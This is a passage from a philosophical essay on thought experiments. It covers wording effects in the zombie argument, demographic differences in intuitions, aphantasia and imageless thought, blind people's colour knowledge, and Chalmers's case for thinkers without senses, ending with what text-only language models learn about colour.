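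*On the Identity of Thought Experiments*, by Bokulich and Frappier, compares several views on whether Newton and Mach performed the same thought experiment about a bucket. Roy Sorensen has the strictest standard. He defines a thought experiment as a set of propositions, so changing a single one produces a new thought experiment, even if the ball Galileo drops is purple instead of red. John Norton would ignore the ball's colour because it affects no premise, but he requires the same premises and conclusion. By his standard, Newton and Mach performed two thought experiments. Bokulich's standard is looser. She looks for similar imagined situations and a historical connection between them, and Newton's and Mach's versions have both.

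Bokulich and Frappier think the best standard depends on what we want to know, so they don't choose one. That seems sensible, because a historian tracing what became of Newton's idea needs to be able to say that Mach reused it, while a philosopher checking Mach's argument needs to distinguish it from Newton's.

Letitia Meynell's account fits especially well with the idea that a thought experiment is a text. She distinguishes what is true in the story, which is determined by the text and the shared conventions for reading it, from what each reader adds. Newton and Mach agreed about the rope, the bucket and the rising water, but they added different assumptions about space. Meynell objects to identifying a thought experiment with the reader's mental model, because anyone can check what is in the text, but nobody can check whether two readers who report the same result went through the same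 mental process.

None of these standards requires two versions of a thought experiment to use the same words. If we replace a word with an exact synonym, the propositions, premises and story stay the same, so even Sorensen would presumably count the result as the same thought experiment. If readers' verdicts changed, the cause would have to be something other than the thought experiment's content.

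### "Zombie" or "duplicate"?

Fischer and Sytsma, in *Zombie Intuitions*, made this kind of replacement in Chalmers's zombie story. Their explanation of the result starts with how people understand ordinary words. Someone who reads the word "tomato" assumes within a fraction of a second that the tomato is red. If the text goes on to describe a green one, the assumption normally disappears just as quickly.

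Linguistic salience bias occurs when readers keep making an assumption that the text has ruled out. It affects words with several related senses, one of which is much more familiar than the rest. A writer may use such a word in a less familiar sense that shares some features with the familiar one but excludes others. Because these features usually occur together, the shared ones still bring the excluded ones to mind. Readers cannot fully suppress the excluded features and go on drawing conclusions from them, often without noticing.

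The word "zombie" meets these conditions. Film zombies and philosophical zombies both lack conscious experience, but a film zombie has a rotting body and a lifeless face and eats people, while a philosophical zombie looks and behaves exactly like one of us. In three studies of corpora, which are large collections of real texts, Fischer and Sytsma found that the film sense is by far the most common. It accounted for more than 80 per cent of the uses in a random sample of American English.

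In four surveys, Fischer and Sytsma also found that people associated zombies with a lack of conscious experience but assumed that a being physically and behaviourally indistinguishable from us would be conscious. The philosophical definition therefore gives readers conflicting reasons to judge whether zombies have experience, and Fischer and Sytsma predicted that the word "zombie" would make readers more inclined to judge that they don't.

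Fischer and Sytsma could not simply ask people whether zombies are conceivable, because in a preliminary study about a quarter of lay participants said the same scenario was both conceivable and contradictory, or that it was neither. For the main experiment, they turned Chalmers's notion of positive conceivability into a test. Participants had to imagine the situation, treat it as real and rate what would be true of it.

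All participants read a story in which future scientists scan someone's body and brain and build an exact physical copy, which behaves just like the original person. The story ends by saying that in the copy "all is dark inside". One group's version called the copy a "zombie", and the other's called it a "duplicate". Of the 638 people who qualified, 247 remained after Fischer and Sytsma excluded those who failed attention and comprehension checks.

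People who read "zombie" agreed more strongly that the copy would, for example, move slowly and have a lifeless face, although the story implies that it would move and look like the original. They were also less inclined to say that it would be conscious. Fischer and Sytsma then looked only at the 188 people who accepted that the copy had the same brain and behaved the same way. To have conceived of a zombie in Chalmers's sense, they also had to deny that it had experiences. The table gives the percentage who disagreed with each statement.

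| Statement about the copy | "Zombie" (93 people) | "Duplicate" (95 people) |
|---|---|---|
| It could have conscious experiences | 32.3 | 20.0 |
| It would have an inner life, with feelings and emotions | 39.8 | 20.0 |
| It would be sentient and experience its surroundings | 31.2 | 15.8 |
| There is something it would feel like to be it | 31.2 | 22.1 |

The difference was significant for the first three statements, though the one about conscious experiences reached significance only on a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction. It was not significant for the last statement, which many people seem to have misunderstood.

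Fischer and Sytsma conclude that the bias accounts for up to half of the apparent conceivability of zombies. They also conclude that most lay people cannot positively conceive of zombies, since only 15 to 20 per cent denied that a "duplicate" was conscious when given clearly worded statements. They therefore think the zombie argument fails at its first premise. In an earlier survey, about 60 per cent of philosophers said zombies were conceivable, but that question also used the word "zombie", and other experiments have found that the bias affects philosophers too.

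The evidence about the word is good, if modest. The conclusion that most people cannot conceive of zombies is less secure. Someone who says that the duplicate has feelings may be unable to conceive of an exact copy without experience, or may not have understood "all is dark inside" to mean a lack of experience. One of the surveys showed that people can take the phrase to mean being full of bad thoughts and feelings. Fischer and Sytsma used a metaphor because people who had just read that the copy was not conscious might have repeated this without thinking. They also cite a study with literal wording, in which only 8 and 12 per cent of students gave the corresponding answers, but that study asked whether such cases were possible, not whether they were conceivable.

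Chalmers could also reply that quick ratings by untrained people don't show what is ideally conceivable. Fischer and Sytsma accept that a few people can be right where most are wrong, but they found no sign that the minority was better placed to judge. Education made no difference, and more religious people were slightly less likely to say that the copy was conscious. This is a reason not to rely on the minority's verdict, but it does not show that the zombie story contains a contradiction. The argument also doesn't need the word "zombie", since we can state its first premise in terms of physical facts and facts about experience.

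The result is awkward for the view that readers judge a text, because two texts with the same content produced different verdicts, so readers were not responding to the content alone. But it also helps that view, because careful reading can correct the mistake. Anyone who expects the copy to shuffle along slowly can go back and read that it behaves just like the original. Picturing the copy might even make the mistake worse, if the word "zombie" calls up an image of a rotting corpse. Fischer and Sytsma attribute their results to word associations and did not measure mental imagery, so it is unknown whether such images played any part.

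### Do different people judge the same text differently?

If a verdict depends on the text and on ordinary knowledge, people who share that knowledge should tend to reach the same verdict, even if they differ in other ways. Some of the first studies in experimental philosophy, which tests philosophical claims with surveys and experiments, seemed to show large differences between cultures. In 2019 Joshua Knobe, one of the field's founders, cited 30 studies with 12,696 participants to argue that later research showed the opposite. He called the similarity between groups shocking.

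Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, accuse Knobe of cherry-picking. In a couple of afternoons, with some suggestions from colleagues, they listed 100 studies that report differences in intuition associated with culture, gender, age, personality, religion and other factors. Knobe cites only four of the papers containing these studies. The 100 studies have more than 40 million participants in total, nearly all of them in just three. The other 97 have more than 93,000.

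In one of the most relevant studies on the list, the psychologists Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman collected verdicts on a Gettier case from 950 professors, including 75 philosophers, and from 224 people without advanced degrees. The philosophers' verdicts differed greatly from those of other professors and the public. One possible explanation they suggest is that studying philosophy narrows the range of theories of knowledge that people accept, until their verdicts no longer match how others use the concept.

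Knobe, in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, replies that two groups can differ significantly and still show the same pattern. For example, people in four cultures tended to deny knowledge in Gettier cases. Researchers found a stranger pattern in Western participants, and then again in China and South Korea using Chinese and Korean translations. A mayor signs a contract that he believes will help people as a side effect, unaware that someone has swapped it for a different one, which happens to help them too. Participants tend to say that the mayor did not know he would help. But if he believes that the contract will harm people, and the swapped one happens to harm them, participants tend to say that he did know he would harm them.

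The two sides are partly answering different questions. Stich and Machery count statistically significant differences, but even a tiny difference can be significant in a large study, and their list doesn't show how large the differences are. Knobe asks whether a pattern found in one group also appears in others, and in the cases he describes it does. The difference between philosophers and everyone else is harder to dismiss, because philosophers write the thought experiments and often rely on their own verdicts. The two groups may bring different assumptions to the same text, much as Newton and Mach did.

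Knobe's longer review, *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (2021), extends his claim to experiments in which everyone answers the same question but researchers vary the circumstances. He expected large effects in every experiment he reviews, and admits that he has no idea why they were missing. This is compatible with the zombie results, because Fischer and Sytsma changed the text itself. If verdicts depend on the text, changing the words should be able to shift them even when changing only the circumstances has little effect.

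Stable verdicts need not be true. Knobe reanalysed a large study in which people from many cultures read about a universe where everything that happens follows from what happened before. Of the people asked, 47 per cent said that someone there could have free will and 53 per cent said that they could not. Roughly half must be wrong, even if the split is the same in every country. We also can't tell from a stable verdict how people reached it, just as we couldn't from the survey about Mary.

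### Do arguments change verdicts?

Some philosophers think that verdicts on thought experiments rest on arguments, not on a bare reaction to the story. In Gettier's case, the argument would be that Smith is right only by luck. If these philosophers are right, people should change their verdict when they read a good argument for a different one.

In 2017 Tomasz Wysocki published a cross-cultural experiment on Gettier cases, in which arguments did not affect people's judgements in the way philosophers had expected. Other researchers later ran three experiments with Chinese participants, using eleven thought experiments from several areas of philosophy. Arguments significantly affected the participants' judgements in most of the eleven.

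The results are compatible if verdicts on Gettier cases are unusually hard to change. Wysocki's result is a problem for the view that these verdicts rest on arguments, but less of one for the view that readers judge a text. Someone might see from the story that Smith is merely lucky, and then find that further argument adds nothing. The later result fits the textual view better, since participants changed their judgements after reading more text. But arguments can also influence people by suggesting which answer the researchers favour, and even a reader persuaded for good reasons may have reached the original verdict in some other way.

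To find out what a verdict rests on, researchers could ask people to defend it. An ordinary questionnaire records only someone's first answer. In the Socratic questionnaires on the website ux-phi's *Experiments*, an interlocutor asks readers to explain their answer and then tests the explanation. The site has versions for Gettier cases and for Mary. If readers defended their verdicts by pointing to facts in the story, that would support the textual view, though people don't always know why they believe something.

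### Feeling drawn to both answers

Knobe (2026), in *Conflicting Intuitions*, argues that with long-debated philosophical questions the conflict is mostly within each person. He distinguishes an intuition, which pulls someone towards an answer, from a belief about which answer is correct. A split in people's answers about Mary therefore doesn't show that they have opposite intuitions, since someone who feels pulled both ways still has to choose one answer.

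One of Knobe's examples is about how to interpret a text. To stop loud parties, a town bans making music at home after midnight within 50 feet of another person. Someone comes home late and sings to herself, almost inaudibly. She seems to violate the wording of the rule but not its purpose. Knobe reports that he immediately felt both that she had broken the rule and that she hadn't. In a study by Flanagan and colleagues, each participant judged four cases. In two of them someone violated the wording of a rule but not its purpose, and in the other two someone violated the purpose but not the wording. Most people did not consistently follow either the wording or the purpose.

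That evidence is indirect, because someone could feel only one pull in each case and a different one in the next. Knobe and Ivar Hannikainen have since looked for the conflict directly, in two studies covering fifteen thought experiments. In one, participants reported their own reactions. The other used mouse-tracking, which records the cursor's path as someone chooses an answer; a bend towards the other option suggests the person was drawn to it. According to the abstract of their April 2026 talk on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, both studies found conflicting intuitions, and people who rejected an answer were more likely to feel drawn to it when it was more popular.

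People who give an unusual answer are therefore often drawn to the common one too. Frank Jackson, for example, still feels the pull of the verdict about Mary that he gave up. The finding may also help explain why a single word can matter so much. If people are drawn both to saying that an exact copy would be conscious and to saying that it would not, even a slight influence from the word "zombie" could decide their answer.

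For the textual view, this means that a reader can first feel drawn to an answer and then reject it after checking it against the story and the premises. But mouse-tracking shows only that someone hesitated, not why. Like the other studies of wording, groups and arguments, Knobe and Hannikainen's did not measure imagery, so a vivid image might have drawn some readers toward one of the two answers.

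In questions about personal identity, something like imagining from the inside might explain why the wording matters. Knobe describes a theory by Shaun Nichols, on which people have two conceptions of the self, one tied to certain traits and one tied to none. The second lets someone make sense of having been a mosquito in a previous life. Nichols traces it to episodic memory, in which we remember an event from a particular point of view. If Nichols is right, Williams's torture story may appeal to the second conception and his exchange story to the first. That would explain why one reader can find both convincing, but it would not show which story is right about who survives.

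Two conflicting intuitions about a case might sometimes both be right. In one study, people read about Phineas, a kind man who becomes cruel after a spike goes through his head. Knobe, quoted in Weinberg's *Where Intuitions Conflict* (2026), asks whether a theory could explain how this man is clearly Phineas in one sense but not truly Phineas in a deeper sense. He suspects that such a theory is possible for some philosophical questions and impossible for others, and he thinks that further studies of ordinary intuitions cannot settle which questions allow one.

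## Can readers who lack the images, or the sensation itself, judge these stories?

Surveys of readers' verdicts don't record what anyone pictured, so they can't show whether picturing was necessary. Better evidence would come from people who form no mental images and people who have never had the sensation that a story is about.

### People without a mind's eye

In 1880 the psychologist Francis Galton asked people to picture their breakfast table and describe the image. Many of the scientists he asked protested that mental imagery was unknown to them. Few researchers took this up until the neurologist Adam Zeman described a man who had lost the ability to form mental images in middle age. Twenty-one people then contacted Zeman to say that they had the same condition but had never been able to form images. In 2015 he and his colleagues named it aphantasia.

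Researchers usually measure visual imagery with the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire, which asks people to picture scenes such as a rising sun or a familiar shop and rate sixteen details from 1 (no image at all) to 5 (as vivid as normal vision). Scores run from 16 to 80 and average about 55 to 60. Zeman (2024), in *Aphantasia and hyperphantasia*, estimates that about 1 per cent of people get the lowest possible score and that 2 to 6 per cent score 32 or less.

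Researchers disagree about where aphantasia begins. Phillips (2025), in *Aphantasia reimagined*, notes that studies set the cutoff at a questionnaire score of 23, 25 or 32. A person with eight moderately clear images and eight blanks would score 32, despite having some imagery. The questionnaire also covers only sight. Phillips considers himself aphantasic but has a perfectly good "mind's ear". In one study he cites, about 24 per cent of aphantasics reported no imagery in any sense. Krempel (2023), in *Aphantasia, Unsymbolized Thinking and Conscious Thought*, cites another in which 34 per cent did. Readers with no imagery in any sense matter most here, because a reader who lacks only a mind's eye might still imagine a sound or a touch.

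Several measurements suggest that aphantasics differ from other people in their imagery, not just in how cautiously they describe it. When your two eyes are shown different pictures, you tend to see one and then the other, and imagining one beforehand makes you more likely to see it first. In people with aphantasia, imagining had virtually no effect. Most people's pupils also narrow when they imagine looking into a sunny sky. Aphantasics' pupils respond normally to real light but not to imagined light.

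People with aphantasia still manage everyday life well. On standard memory tests they do as well as others or somewhat worse, and they are over-represented in mathematics, computing and science. They can also answer questions that most of us would answer by picturing something, such as whether grass or a pine tree is a darker green, though one group of them took longer than usual.

### Hume's triangles

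David Hume would not have expected people without mental imagery to reason about anything general. He thought the mind can think about a general idea only through a particular image, so that we must picture some triangle to think about triangles, or replay some scene of fairness or its violation to think about justice. If he was right, nobody without imagery could judge any of the thought experiments, because the verdicts concern general ideas such as knowledge, understanding and survival.

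Tooming and Jakapi (2026), in *Aphantasia as a challenge for humean abstraction*, use aphantasia to argue against him, roughly as follows:

1. If Hume is right, abstract thought requires using mental images in imagination.
2. People with severe aphantasia can't use mental images in this way.
3. They can think abstractly.
4. So Hume is wrong.

The argument is valid, and it is hard to deny that aphantasics think abstractly, since many have jobs that require it. The premise that they can't use images is easier to challenge. Research in Estonia's *Aphantasia challenges a centuries-old theory of abstract thought* (2026) describes the replies that Tooming and Jakapi reject. Aphantasics might use imagined sounds or textures instead, but some have no imagery in any of the senses. They might have involuntary images, but Hume's theory requires images that we can call up and compare at least partly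 at will. Krempel and Monzel (2024), in *Aphantasia and involuntary imagery*, also argue that aphantasia affects several forms of involuntary imagery.

Aphantasics may think about triangles using the word "triangle", or a bare sense of how three sides are arranged. Tooming and Jakapi answer that neither possibility is compatible with Hume's account, because he thinks we need images to understand the word, and a bare arrangement lacks the sensory richness he attributes to ideas. Both are still quite plausible descriptions of how aphantasics think. A reader who judged Gettier's case by reasoning in words would not need imagined sensation.

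A follower of Hume could also treat aphantasics as a harmless exception to a theory that fits everyone else. Tooming and Jakapi think this would make the minds of aphantasics and other people implausibly different. But Tooming told Nautilus in *What a Picture of a Dog Has to Do with Reason and Logic* (2026) that the same ability may work in very different ways in different people, which is hard to reconcile with that objection. Either way, if some readers can judge a thought experiment without images, images are not necessary for judging it, however much the rest of us rely on them.

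Hume's view has another problem that doesn't depend on aphantasia. *Conceivability and possibility*, a paper about Humean views of imagination, considers images that represent things only by resembling them. Someone limited to such images could apparently imagine only the colours, shapes, sizes and movements of physical objects. They could picture Smith and the coins but not imagine that Smith lacks knowledge.

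Tooming accepts that his argument doesn't refute a more modest view, which he suspects John Locke held. On that view, perception provides the materials for thought, and after that we can think without images. Aphantasics can see, so they aren't a counterexample. People who have never had the sensation in question are a better test.

### Thoughts without pictures or words

Some philosophers hold that every conscious thought involves some kind of imagery, so that aphantasics who don't picture triangles may still hear their thoughts as a silent voice. Krempel argues against them, and much of her evidence comes from the psychologist Russell Hurlburt. He gave people a beeper that went off at random times, and they noted what they had been experiencing just then. One participant, Abigail, had been wondering whether her friend Julio would pick her up in his car or his pickup truck, and reported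 that no words or images were involved. In a study of 30 people, 22 reported at least one such thought. These thoughts made up 22 per cent of all the samples, compared with 26 per cent for inner speech.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers suggests that people in these cases had images but forgot them, or worked out afterwards what they must have been thinking. Krempel replies that he trusts the same reports when people say they had images. With practice, Hurlburt's participants also grew more confident at telling the two kinds of experience apart. Abigail could have made sense of her own behaviour without attributing such a specific question to herself.

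Total aphantasics are a harder case for Carruthers. If a thought has to involve imagery before we can reason with it, remember it or report it, they should be incapable of conscious reflection. But aphantasics score slightly higher on IQ tests than people with extremely vivid imagery.

In *What can aphantasia tell us about conscious thought?* Preston Lennon goes further and argues that imageless thoughts also feel like something to the person who has them. He relies partly on posts by aphantasics in an online forum, one of whom writes, "I just think. There aren't words or images that go with it." A few forum posts are thin evidence for a special kind of experience, and people can mean several things when they say they "feel" a thought. Krempel's claim is enough for readers of thought experiments. To judge Gettier's case, they have to be able to reason about the verdict and give grounds for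 it, whether or not doing so feels like anything.

### Hidden images and spared ones

The most serious reply to all these arguments is that aphantasics have mental images without being aware of them. This would explain why they do so well on tests that seem to require imagery. When they decide whether two drawings show the same object from different angles, for example, their response times and errors follow much the same pattern as other people's, although those who score 16 on the questionnaire are slower. In another experiment, people saw a striped patch for a quarter of a second and had to report its tilt nine seconds later. On half the trials they also had to remember a sequence of dots in the meantime, to make it harder to store the tilt in words. People who reported no imagery did as well as the others.

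*The diversity of consciousness* (Monzel, Digard and Zeman, 2026) reports a standard for deciding whether brain activity amounts to unconscious imagery. The activity should occur in the relevant sensory areas, differ according to what the person is imagining, and resemble the activity that occurs when they perceive the thing. In one study described by Phillips, researchers could tell from activity in aphantasics' early visual areas which features they were trying to imagine. But unlike other people's, these patterns didn't carry over to perception, so they didn't meet the third condition.

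The behavioural evidence is mixed. Tooming and Jakapi rely on a recent study in which neither conscious nor unconscious imagery influenced what severe aphantasics saw, though Tooming acknowledges that nobody has replicated it. Mckilliam and Kirberg (2025), in *Aphantasia and the unconscious imagery hypothesis*, find that a surprising number of people who report no imagery show a significant influence of imagery on what they see. They also stress how hard it is to study unconscious imagery.

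Even if readers who lack conscious images have unconscious ones, that would not show that readers need imagined sensation, because imagined sensation is an experience and these readers would not be having one. It would show that their brains were doing something more like perceiving than like following an argument, which would count against the view that they work from the text by reasoning alone.

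Phillips instead thinks that most aphantasics lack only visual-object imagery, which represents how things look, including their colours. On this view, they still have spatial imagery, which represents how things are laid out and how they move, and need not look like anything. Brain damage can destroy either kind without the other. Of two patients described in 1985, one was bad at imagining colours, faces and animals but excellent at imagining layouts, and the other was the reverse. Phillips thinks the questionnaire misses spatial imagery because it measures only how vivid an image is. This would explain why aphantasics can mentally rotate objects even though their pupils do not respond to an imagined sun.

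*Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* reports an experiment that fits this well. People had to imagine pairs of things and compare them, for example by deciding whether a beaver or a fox is longer. Aphantasics were as accurate as others but slower in every category except spatial layouts. The man who lost his imagery in middle age fits less well, because he passed a rotation test but said he did it by matching individual blocks and angles.

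If Phillips is right, aphantasics are not ideal test subjects for every thought experiment. Salis and Frigg presumed that people with poor imagery could follow Galileo's argument about the ball in the frictionless cavity. Even if researchers confirmed this, the readers might have used spatial imagery to follow the ball up the slope, and they could do the same with Gendler's elephants. But a tomato's colour is not spatial, and on Phillips's view aphantasics lack colour imagery. Aphantasia is therefore a much better test for the story of Mary.

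Lifelong aphantasia also causes trouble for Laurence Nemirow's view that knowing what an experience is like is knowing how to imagine it. People with the condition see red every day but can't picture it. It would be odd to say that they don't know what seeing red is like, at least while they are looking at something red. David Lewis's view has less trouble because it also counts the ability to recognise the colour, which they have. Nemirow could say that they lose the knowledge whenever they look away. Their correct answers about grass and pine trees make that harder to believe, though they may just remember that pine trees are dark.

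Dawes, Keogh and colleagues (2020) found in *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia* that aphantasics also report less vivid memories of their lives and less vivid imagined futures. Phillips warns that studies which find less detail in what aphantasics recall may partly reflect caution about what they report. In one of these studies, aphantasics drew fewer objects from memory than other people did, but they also added fewer objects that had never been there.

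If readers of the teleporter case decide whether they would survive the trip by picturing themselves waking up on Mars, aphantasics should find the question harder or answer it differently. Velleman's argument suggests that aphantasics might be better off without the image, since people can picture the view from the cubicle on Mars whether or not they will be the ones who see it.

### When pictures slow reasoning down

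Imagery can also interfere with reasoning. Knauff and Johnson-Laird (2003), in *Reasoning and the Visual-Impedance Hypothesis*, distinguished between relations that are easy to picture and relations that are easy to arrange in space. "Cleaner than" is easy to picture, but the picture has no scale on which to place things. "Further north than" is easy to arrange in space but hard to picture. "Above" is easy in both ways, and "smarter than" is easy in neither. They chose these examples from students' ratings of many relations.

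They then gave 24 people 32 short reasoning problems about a dog, a cat, an ape and sometimes a bird. In one, the dog is cleaner than the cat and the ape is dirtier than the cat, and the question is whether it follows that the dog is cleaner than the ape. It does. The table gives the average time for correct answers.

| Kind of relation | Example | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | further north than | 3.5 |
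| Visual and spatial | above | 3.7 |
| Neither | smarter than | 3.8 |
| Visual | cleaner than | 4.5 |

Only the slowing for visual relations was statistically reliable. People answered about 74 per cent of the problems correctly, and the kind of relation made no significant difference to their accuracy. In an earlier experiment, visual relations had slowed people by a similar amount, about 0.7 seconds, compared with relations that were neither visual nor spatial.

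Knauff and Johnson-Laird think that people reason with abstract models of how things are ordered, and that an image of a dirty dog adds details they then have to ignore. They also scanned the brains of 12 men who heard such problems through headphones and solved them. Only the problems with visual relations activated part of the visual cortex, which is some evidence that the men were forming pictures.

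If this is right, people who form no mental pictures should not slow down on visual problems. Le Clézio, Delem and colleagues (2026) tested this online in *Is Aphantasia Characterized By a Different Cognitive Style That Shapes Reasoning?* According to Aphantasia Network's *When Mental Images Get in the Way*, people with typical imagery were about 2.4 seconds slower on visual problems than on other problems, those with weak imagery 2.2 seconds, and complete aphantasics 1.3 seconds. People with typical imagery were also slightly less accurate on the visual problems. The Network concludes that the effect largely disappeared in people with no imagery. But 1.3 seconds is not a small delay, and it was statistically unclear whether this group showed an effect. *The impact of mental images on reasoning*, the full paper, more cautiously describes the result for aphantasics as inconclusive in its abstract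 and suggests that the effect may be smaller for them.

These experiments tested very simple deductions, and the pictures mainly slowed people down. The results are most relevant to checking whether an argument is valid. A reader working through Searle's three-line argument, or Parfit's argument about division, gains nothing from a vivid picture of squiggles or an operating theatre, and the picture may take up some attention. But the experiments don't show that imagery is useless for deciding whether a premise is true.

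### Reading without fear

Marcus Wicken, Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson tested what happens when people with aphantasia read frightening stories. According to ZME Science, each participant sat alone in a dark room and read a story on a screen while electrodes on the skin measured sweating. In one story, the reader is in the water at a beach, then sees dark flashes in the distant waves and people on the shore pointing. People with imagery sweated more as the stories went on, but aphantasics hardly responded. The two groups responded similarly to frightening pictures, so aphantasics are capable of fear.

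The aphantasics had probably paid attention, because the researchers checked that participants could summarise the stories and left out any trials where they couldn't. Zeman offers the natural interpretation that people usually form an image after reading the words and before feeling the emotion. Aphantasics seem to understand a story without the bodily reaction that most people have to it.

In a 2024 study by Laura Speed, Lynn Eekhof and Marloes Mak, aphantasics were also less absorbed in a short story than other readers and felt less sympathy for its characters. Readers of philosophy are usually expected to judge characters rather than sympathise with them, but sympathy may affect how much they take from stories such as Thomson's about the violinist.

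Therapists sometimes treat a fear by having the patient imagine the feared thing until the fear fades. Monzel, Agren and colleagues (2025), in *Propositional Thought Is Sufficient for Imaginal Extinction*, compared aphantasics with two control groups and concluded that thinking about the feared thing is enough to reduce the fear, even without picturing it. So thought can still affect fear in people who lack imagery.

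Fear matters most in Bernard Williams's torture story, because he thinks a theory of personal identity has to respect it. An aphantasic who read the captor's speech would presumably sweat less. If they still said they had every reason to be afraid, their verdict would come from something like Williams's principle that no change in a person's memories will stop them from feeling pain. If they were less inclined to say so, that would suggest the story persuades most readers through what they imagine feeling.

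### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have tested people with aphantasia on Gettier's case, Mary, the Chinese Room or the teleporter. The evidence so far comes from rotation tasks, memory tests and stories about sharks and aeroplanes, so it bears only indirectly on how they judge philosophical thought experiments.

The study would not be hard to design. Researchers would recruit people who score 16 on the questionnaire and record separately which of them have no imagery in any of the senses. They would check these reports with the test that shows the two eyes different pictures. The comparison group would have typical imagery, and a third group could have extremely vivid imagery. The groups would need similar levels of education and scientific training, because aphantasics are unusually likely to work in science, and scientists may be more sympathetic to physicalism.

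Every participant would read the same stories, answer comprehension questions, give a verdict, say how confident they were and explain their reasons. Some stories should involve shape and movement, such as Galileo's cavity, where spatial imagery could help. Williams's two versions of the body exchange should also be included, to see whether the torture version loses its force.

Such a study would have to be fairly large. In the American survey, 82 per cent gave the usual verdict on Mary. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop to 72 per cent among aphantasics, researchers would need about 270 people in each group. If only one person in a hundred scores 16, they would have to screen about 27,000 randomly chosen people to find that many. Recruiting volunteers would be easier, since about 17,000 members of the public have contacted Zeman's laboratory.

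If aphantasics gave the same verdicts as everyone else and defended them equally well, that would be strong evidence that visual imagery isn't needed for those verdicts. A difference would be harder to interpret, because aphantasia is associated with autism and poorer memory of one's own life, and either might affect how someone judges a story about whether a person survives.

### Colour for people who have never seen it

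People blind from birth are the closest real counterparts to Mary in her room because, unlike people with aphantasia, they have never seen red. But none of them knows everything there is to know about the physics and neuroscience of colour.

In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared what 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people knew about how animals look. Participants put animals in order of size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups largely agreed about size, shape and texture, but not about colour.

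The pattern of disagreement suggests that blind participants worked out what animals are like from what kind of animal they are and where they live, rather than by remembering what sighted people told them. For example, they tended to treat bats as having the texture of mammals and the shape of birds. If they had relied on sighted people's descriptions, colour should have been the easiest feature to learn, because sighted people found it the easiest to put into words.

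In a 2021 study by Kim, Bedny and colleagues, blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a colour than two cars were. They also gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do. The blind participants had a better grasp of how colour works than of which things have which colours.

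These findings support the idea that Mary could learn a great deal about colour in her room, but they don't show whether she learns anything by leaving it. The researchers studied what people know about colours, without testing whether seeing a colour would teach them something more. A person can explain why stop signs are all the same colour without knowing what that colour looks like.

They do make it likely that a blind reader can understand Mary's story. Such a reader knows that colours are visible, that they vary systematically, and that sighted people can tell them apart at a glance. Blind readers have also had experiences that no description prepared them for, such as smelling coffee, and can reasonably suppose that seeing red is similar. So they seem able to judge that Mary learns something, but we can't be sure they would agree with sighted readers until somebody asks them.

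### Thinkers with no senses at all

Blind readers can still hear, touch, taste and smell. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) considers what he calls pure thinkers, beings who have no imagery and have never had any senses, including bodily ones. In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case, a man who comes into existence fully formed, floating in the air with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart. Avicenna thought the man would still be sure that he existed. But the floating man isn't quite a pure thinker, because he has senses but isn't using them.

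Aristotle wrote that the soul never thinks without an image, and Aquinas that nothing is in the intellect that was not first in the senses, though both made an exception for angels. Chalmers rejects the view that thinking requires having been able to sense. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A thinker with no senses is conceivable, at least at first sight.
2. Whatever is conceivable at first sight is possible, unless there is some reason to think otherwise.
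3. Nothing we know about thinking gives us such a reason.
4. So a thinker with no senses is possible.

Chalmers mainly argues that nothing we know gives us reason to think that all thought requires the senses. Some theories connect thought to the senses, the body or the surrounding world, and he accepts weak versions of them, on which some thoughts depend on these connections. Our concept of red, for example, plausibly depends on sight. He finds it much harder to believe that every thought depends on such connections, because it is unclear what sense someone would need to think that two plus two is four. He also considers the suggestion that human thinking has some hidden essence that involves the senses, so that Martians or machines without it might be doing something else, which he calls "schminking". He replies that a being that schminks would be thinking, or doing something just as good.

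Chalmers admits that this brisk overview is not a decisive argument. His argument about zombies also moves from what seems conceivable to what is possible, though it sets a higher standard for what counts as conceivable. That step is disputed, and readers who reject the zombie argument may hesitate here too. But a being that only does arithmetic is a much more modest thing to conceive of than an exact physical copy of our world without experience. No human being is a pure thinker, and Chalmers thinks a person born with no working senses would very likely never learn to think at all.

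A pure thinker could think about numbers, causes and truth, and about itself. It could even form hypotheses about an outside world, such as that something causes its thoughts. It could not fully grasp concepts such as red, loud or painful, and at best would understand them as Mary understands "red" in her room. Chalmers then supposes that the thinker can also receive and produce language without hearing or seeing it. Such a being could learn about water or Barack Obama from what others told it, as we learn about people we have never met, but it still could not fully master "red".

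On this account, such a being could judge Gettier's case, since the verdict depends on belief, truth, evidence and luck. It seems able to judge Searle's room too, because rules, symbols and understanding are not sensory. The teleporter would be harder. The being could follow the argument about whether both people who result from the division can be Parfit, but it would have only a partial idea of the pain that the victim in Williams's torture story will feel.

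Mary's story is the hardest for a being that has never sensed anything, because it would lack all sensory experience, not just the kind Mary lacks. Chalmers supposes, though, that pure thinkers are conscious and know what it is like to think and reason. Such a being might notice that describing a train of thought isn't the same as having it, and generalise from there. That is a guess, and his argument doesn't show that the being would succeed.

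### What language models learn about colour from text

Part of Chalmers's interest is in language models. Critics argue that models trained only on text can't think or understand because they have no senses. Chalmers concludes that this argument fails, though he doesn't claim that language models think.

He also cites evidence that text carries more information about the senses than we might expect. The computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and her colleagues found that models trained on text about colours arrange them almost the same way as models also given images. A text-only model can therefore learn something like which colours are close to each other. This is knowledge of how colours are related, like that of the blind participants who knew that two stop signs should match.

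In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues published a larger comparison in Nature Human Behaviour, using people's and language models' ratings of about 4,400 words. Some of the rated features had little to do with the senses or movement, such as how emotionally arousing a word is. Others concerned how strongly people experience the thing through a particular sense, or through actions with a particular part of the body. The models' ratings were most like people's for the features unrelated to the senses or movement, less similar for sensory features, and hardly similar at all for features related to movement. Models that had also learned from images came closer to human ratings on features related to sight.

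The two results are compatible, because a model might learn how colours are ordered without learning how much people experience flowers through smell. Xu's team tested models from the generation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Later models have surpassed these, so the size of the gap may have changed.

Both findings bear mainly on Mary, because they concern how much someone could learn about the senses from text, which is close to what Jackson asks about her black-and-white lectures. But the studies test whether a model's answers match people's, and Mary could match everyone's answers before she left her room.

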